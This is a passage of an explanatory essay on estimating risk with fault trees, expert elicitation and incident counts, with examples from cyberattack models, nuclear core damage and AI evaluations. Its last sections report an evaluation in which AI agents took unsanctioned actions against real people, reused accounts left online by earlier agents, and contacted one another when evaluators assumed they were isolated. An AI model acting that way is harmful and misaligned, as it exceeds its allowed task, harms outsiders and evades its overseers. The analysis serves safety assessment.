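These models account for linked failures by making the probability of each step conditional on the earlier steps. Assessors can base some of these probabilities on tests. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that as partial evidence for one step, after considering how the test differed from real use. They estimate the other probabilities by judgement. If an assessor can place each of three probabilities only within a tenfold range, their product can vary by a factor of a thousand.

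When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and the final assessment keeps the highest remaining estimate to guard against optimism. The summary also reports only the highest-rated scenario for each group of checklist items, which can understate the total risk. For example, twenty scenarios that never coincide and each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 have a combined probability of 1 in 50. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios in each band.

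Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may arrive at different estimates, and that nobody can properly validate estimates for events that have never happened. They leave failures correlated across several AI systems to future work.

### Expected losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate probability distributions instead of bands. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each, the expected annual loss is

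attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × loss per successful attack

They first estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using past cases and reports from governments, police and security companies. Nobody has measured how much AI changes each factor, so they ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve a particular problem from one of two sets of hacking tasks, and to estimate the factor for attackers who have that system.

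The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which has ten factors and five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and reasoning at a workshop and revise their estimates, which is a form of the Delphi method.

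Murray and colleagues turn each answer into a distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use one with a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the minimum, m is the most likely value and b is the maximum. With a minimum of 10 attackers, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 120, the mean is 35. The long upper tail pulls the mean well above the best guess.

A computer then draws values from these distributions many times and multiplies them. In each draw, it picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's answers, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may also be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks that cost $1 million each, and another expects 100 that cost $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. If the computer picked an expert separately for each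 factor, the average would be $302.5 million.

An attack takes several steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. The experts estimate each step's chance of success given the AI system's ability and the success of the previous step. Including ability accounts for one cause the steps share, since a better system may help with every step.

Conditioning on only the previous step can still miss some dependence. Suppose half of all targets are so weak that every step succeeds, and on the rest each step independently succeeds half the time. A three-step attack then succeeds on 56% of targets. Conditioning each step on only the one before it gives 52%, because the estimate for the third step includes targets on which the second would succeed but the first would fail. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates gives 42%. In practice, an expert will probably picture an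 attack that has already completed all the earlier steps, which gives the right answer.

The model assumes independence when an attacker can try several techniques and needs only one to work. Two techniques that each work 30% of the time then give a 51% chance of success. If both techniques always succeed or fail together because they face the same defence, the chance stays at 30%.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts. They compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the model's. The five simulated experts' estimates also differed less from one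 another than the human experts' did, as one might expect from a single model.

The results suggest that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in two. The decreases may be partly because the language model's uncertainty ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example, cutting the maximum from 120 attackers to 30 lowers the mean from 35 to 20, even though the best guess stays the same.

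Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The estimates are hard to check because attackers rarely publicise failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attacks have been attempted. The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities and that defenders don't respond by improving their defences.

### Eighteen catastrophes at 10% each

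Experts have also estimated the probability of catastrophes without using a tree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. For 18 of 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

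These estimates barely constrain the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each of the 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance that at least one would occur would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all occurred together or not at all.

This also makes the estimates hard to test. They imply that an average of 1.8 of the 18 risks will lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030, however the risks are linked. But the chance that none does is 15% if the risks are independent and 90% if they always coincide, so a period without a catastrophe might be only weak evidence against the experts' estimates.

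### Predicted and observed core damage

Nuclear power has the longest record for checking such models. Its analysts calculate a core-damage frequency, the expected number of times a reactor's core suffers serious damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year).

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares a cautious prediction of one event per 10,000 reactor-years with the world's experience of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The predicted rate implies 1 to 1.5 events. The actual count was three or five, depending on whether the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 count as one event or three. The other two events were Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

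The choice of count largely determines whether the prediction looks wrong:

| Events | Reactor-years | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years (95% interval) | Chance of at least this many if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 (0.4 to 5.8) | 19% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3.0 (0.6 to 8.8) | 8% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 (1.1 to 7.8) | 2% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5.0 (1.6 to 11.7) | 0.4% |

The prediction is per reactor, which favours counting five. But these intervals and probabilities assume that events are independent, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Treating the meltdowns as separate events makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as it does with the driverless cars that stopped during a power cut.

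Pooling the world's reactors is also questionable, because Chernobyl's design differed from that of the light-water reactors the prediction covers, and safety has changed over time. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyses 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and finds that the rate of those costing over $20 million fell considerably after Chernobyl. It puts the 2015 rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year. But most of those accidents did not damage a core, so the trend is only indirect evidence about core damage. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents, so the number of accidents is a poor measure of total harm.

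Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that calculations of core damage frequency are biased low because they can't account for dependence between the events that threaten a reactor and the systems that protect it. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami both threatened the reactors and flooded the backup generators.

Suppose something threatens a reactor core once every ten years and the protections fail 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one core-damage event in 10,000 years. But if 1% of the threats are floods that disable the protections half the time, the true frequency is about six in 10,000 years.

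An analyst who thinks of the flood can give it its own branch, with a separate failure probability for the protections. The tree then accounts for the dependence, so the criticism seems too strong for causes that analysts have identified. The criticism is harder to answer for a cause like poor maintenance, which can make threats more frequent while gradually weakening the protections.

Wortman and colleagues add that in practice nobody can observe how prone a reactor is to core damage. A plant whose risk matches the prediction has a 99.4% chance of running for 60 years without core damage, but a plant with ten times that risk still has a 94% chance. The pooled record can therefore suggest that predictions were too low on average, perhaps by a factor of two to five, but it doesn't show which plants' predictions were wrong.

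### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, has argued against relying on component failures to explain accidents. The cause may lie in how the components interact, as with the maintenance assistant that passed on an outdated procedure.

Suppose a company lets one AI agent approve refunds of up to $500 and requires a person to approve larger ones. A second agent splits large orders into several parcels to speed up delivery. A customer who returns a $2,000 order receives four automatic refunds of $500 that nobody reviews. Both agents followed their rules, so a fault tree containing only "the refund agent breaks its limit" and "the reviewer makes a mistake" would give this outcome a probability of zero.

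A fault tree can also include events other than broken parts. For example, an analyst can add "the second agent splits an order" and estimate how often it happens. The checklist used by Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly covers harm that a system causes by succeeding at something its operators don't want, as well as harm from its mistakes.

This is a good reply to Leveson's objection for interactions the analyst has thought of, but the objection still applies to the rest. The total for the listed paths is, at best, a lower limit on the probability of harm. If that total is one in a million tasks and the analyst has missed a path with a probability of one in 100,000, the true figure is about eleven in a million.

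By the same arithmetic as for failure-free miles, it would take about three million tasks without harm to show with 95% confidence that the missing paths cause harm in fewer than one task in a million. A tree is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards and finding weak points than for proving that a system's total risk is very low.

### Incident counts for AI

No record of AI failures yet includes a measure of use comparable to the nuclear industry's count of reactor-years. Because incident registries don't record exposure, or how much the systems are used, a rise in reports can hide a falling failure rate. If the number of reports doubles while use grows tenfold, the failure rate has fallen by 80%, provided that people still report the same share of failures. Pan and colleagues recommend that registries publish the number of systems in use, the hours they spend on tasks or the number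 of tool calls they make. Until registries do, Pan and colleagues use incident reports to study causes and don't calculate rates from them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report describes an evaluation in which agents attempted cyber security challenges 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

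| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with at least one action | Share of runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% (10 to 36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% (0.1 to 15%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% (0 to 8%) |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% (4.0 to 14.6%) |

The overall figure of 8.2% depends on which models AISI tested and how often it tested each one, so it doesn't describe any single model. The Clopper–Pearson intervals assume that the runs were independent.

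The runs were not independent. AISI explains that the 19 actions mostly came from one agent's sustained activity, and that some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. One run could therefore make an unsanctioned action more likely in the next. Suppose the ten affected runs came from only two independent events, each affecting five runs. Observing two events in 122 runs is compatible with an average of 0.24 to 7.2 events. With five runs per event, the interval for the share of affected runs would widen to about 1 to 30%.

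In another evaluation, in July 2026, agents were in contact with one another when evaluators had assumed they were isolated, so their runs were not independent trials either.

Even a correct interval for AISI's test would not give the probability of failure in ordinary use. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the intended task. These conditions probably made unsanctioned actions more likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

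The denominator is also questionable, because it covers only the evaluation in which AISI found the problem. If AISI had done another 1,000 comparable runs without an incident, the combined rate would be 0.9%. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should help settle this.

In this incident, AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it didn't anticipate that they would use it to target real people. A risk model that AISI had drawn up beforehand would probably have left out this path to failure.

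An operator can check the probabilities for the paths in a tree without waiting for harm. In the example with three barriers, triggers occur in 1 of 1,000 tasks, so staging 1,000 triggers tests the barriers as often as a million ordinary tasks would. About 100 staged triggers should get past the first barrier. About 10 of those should also get past the second if the barriers fail independently, or about 50 if the second fails half the time when the first has failed. These results are easy to tell apart, but they apply to ordinary use only if the staged triggers resemble real ones. The operator still needs records of ordinary use to estimate how often triggers occur and to find kinds that nobody thought to stage.
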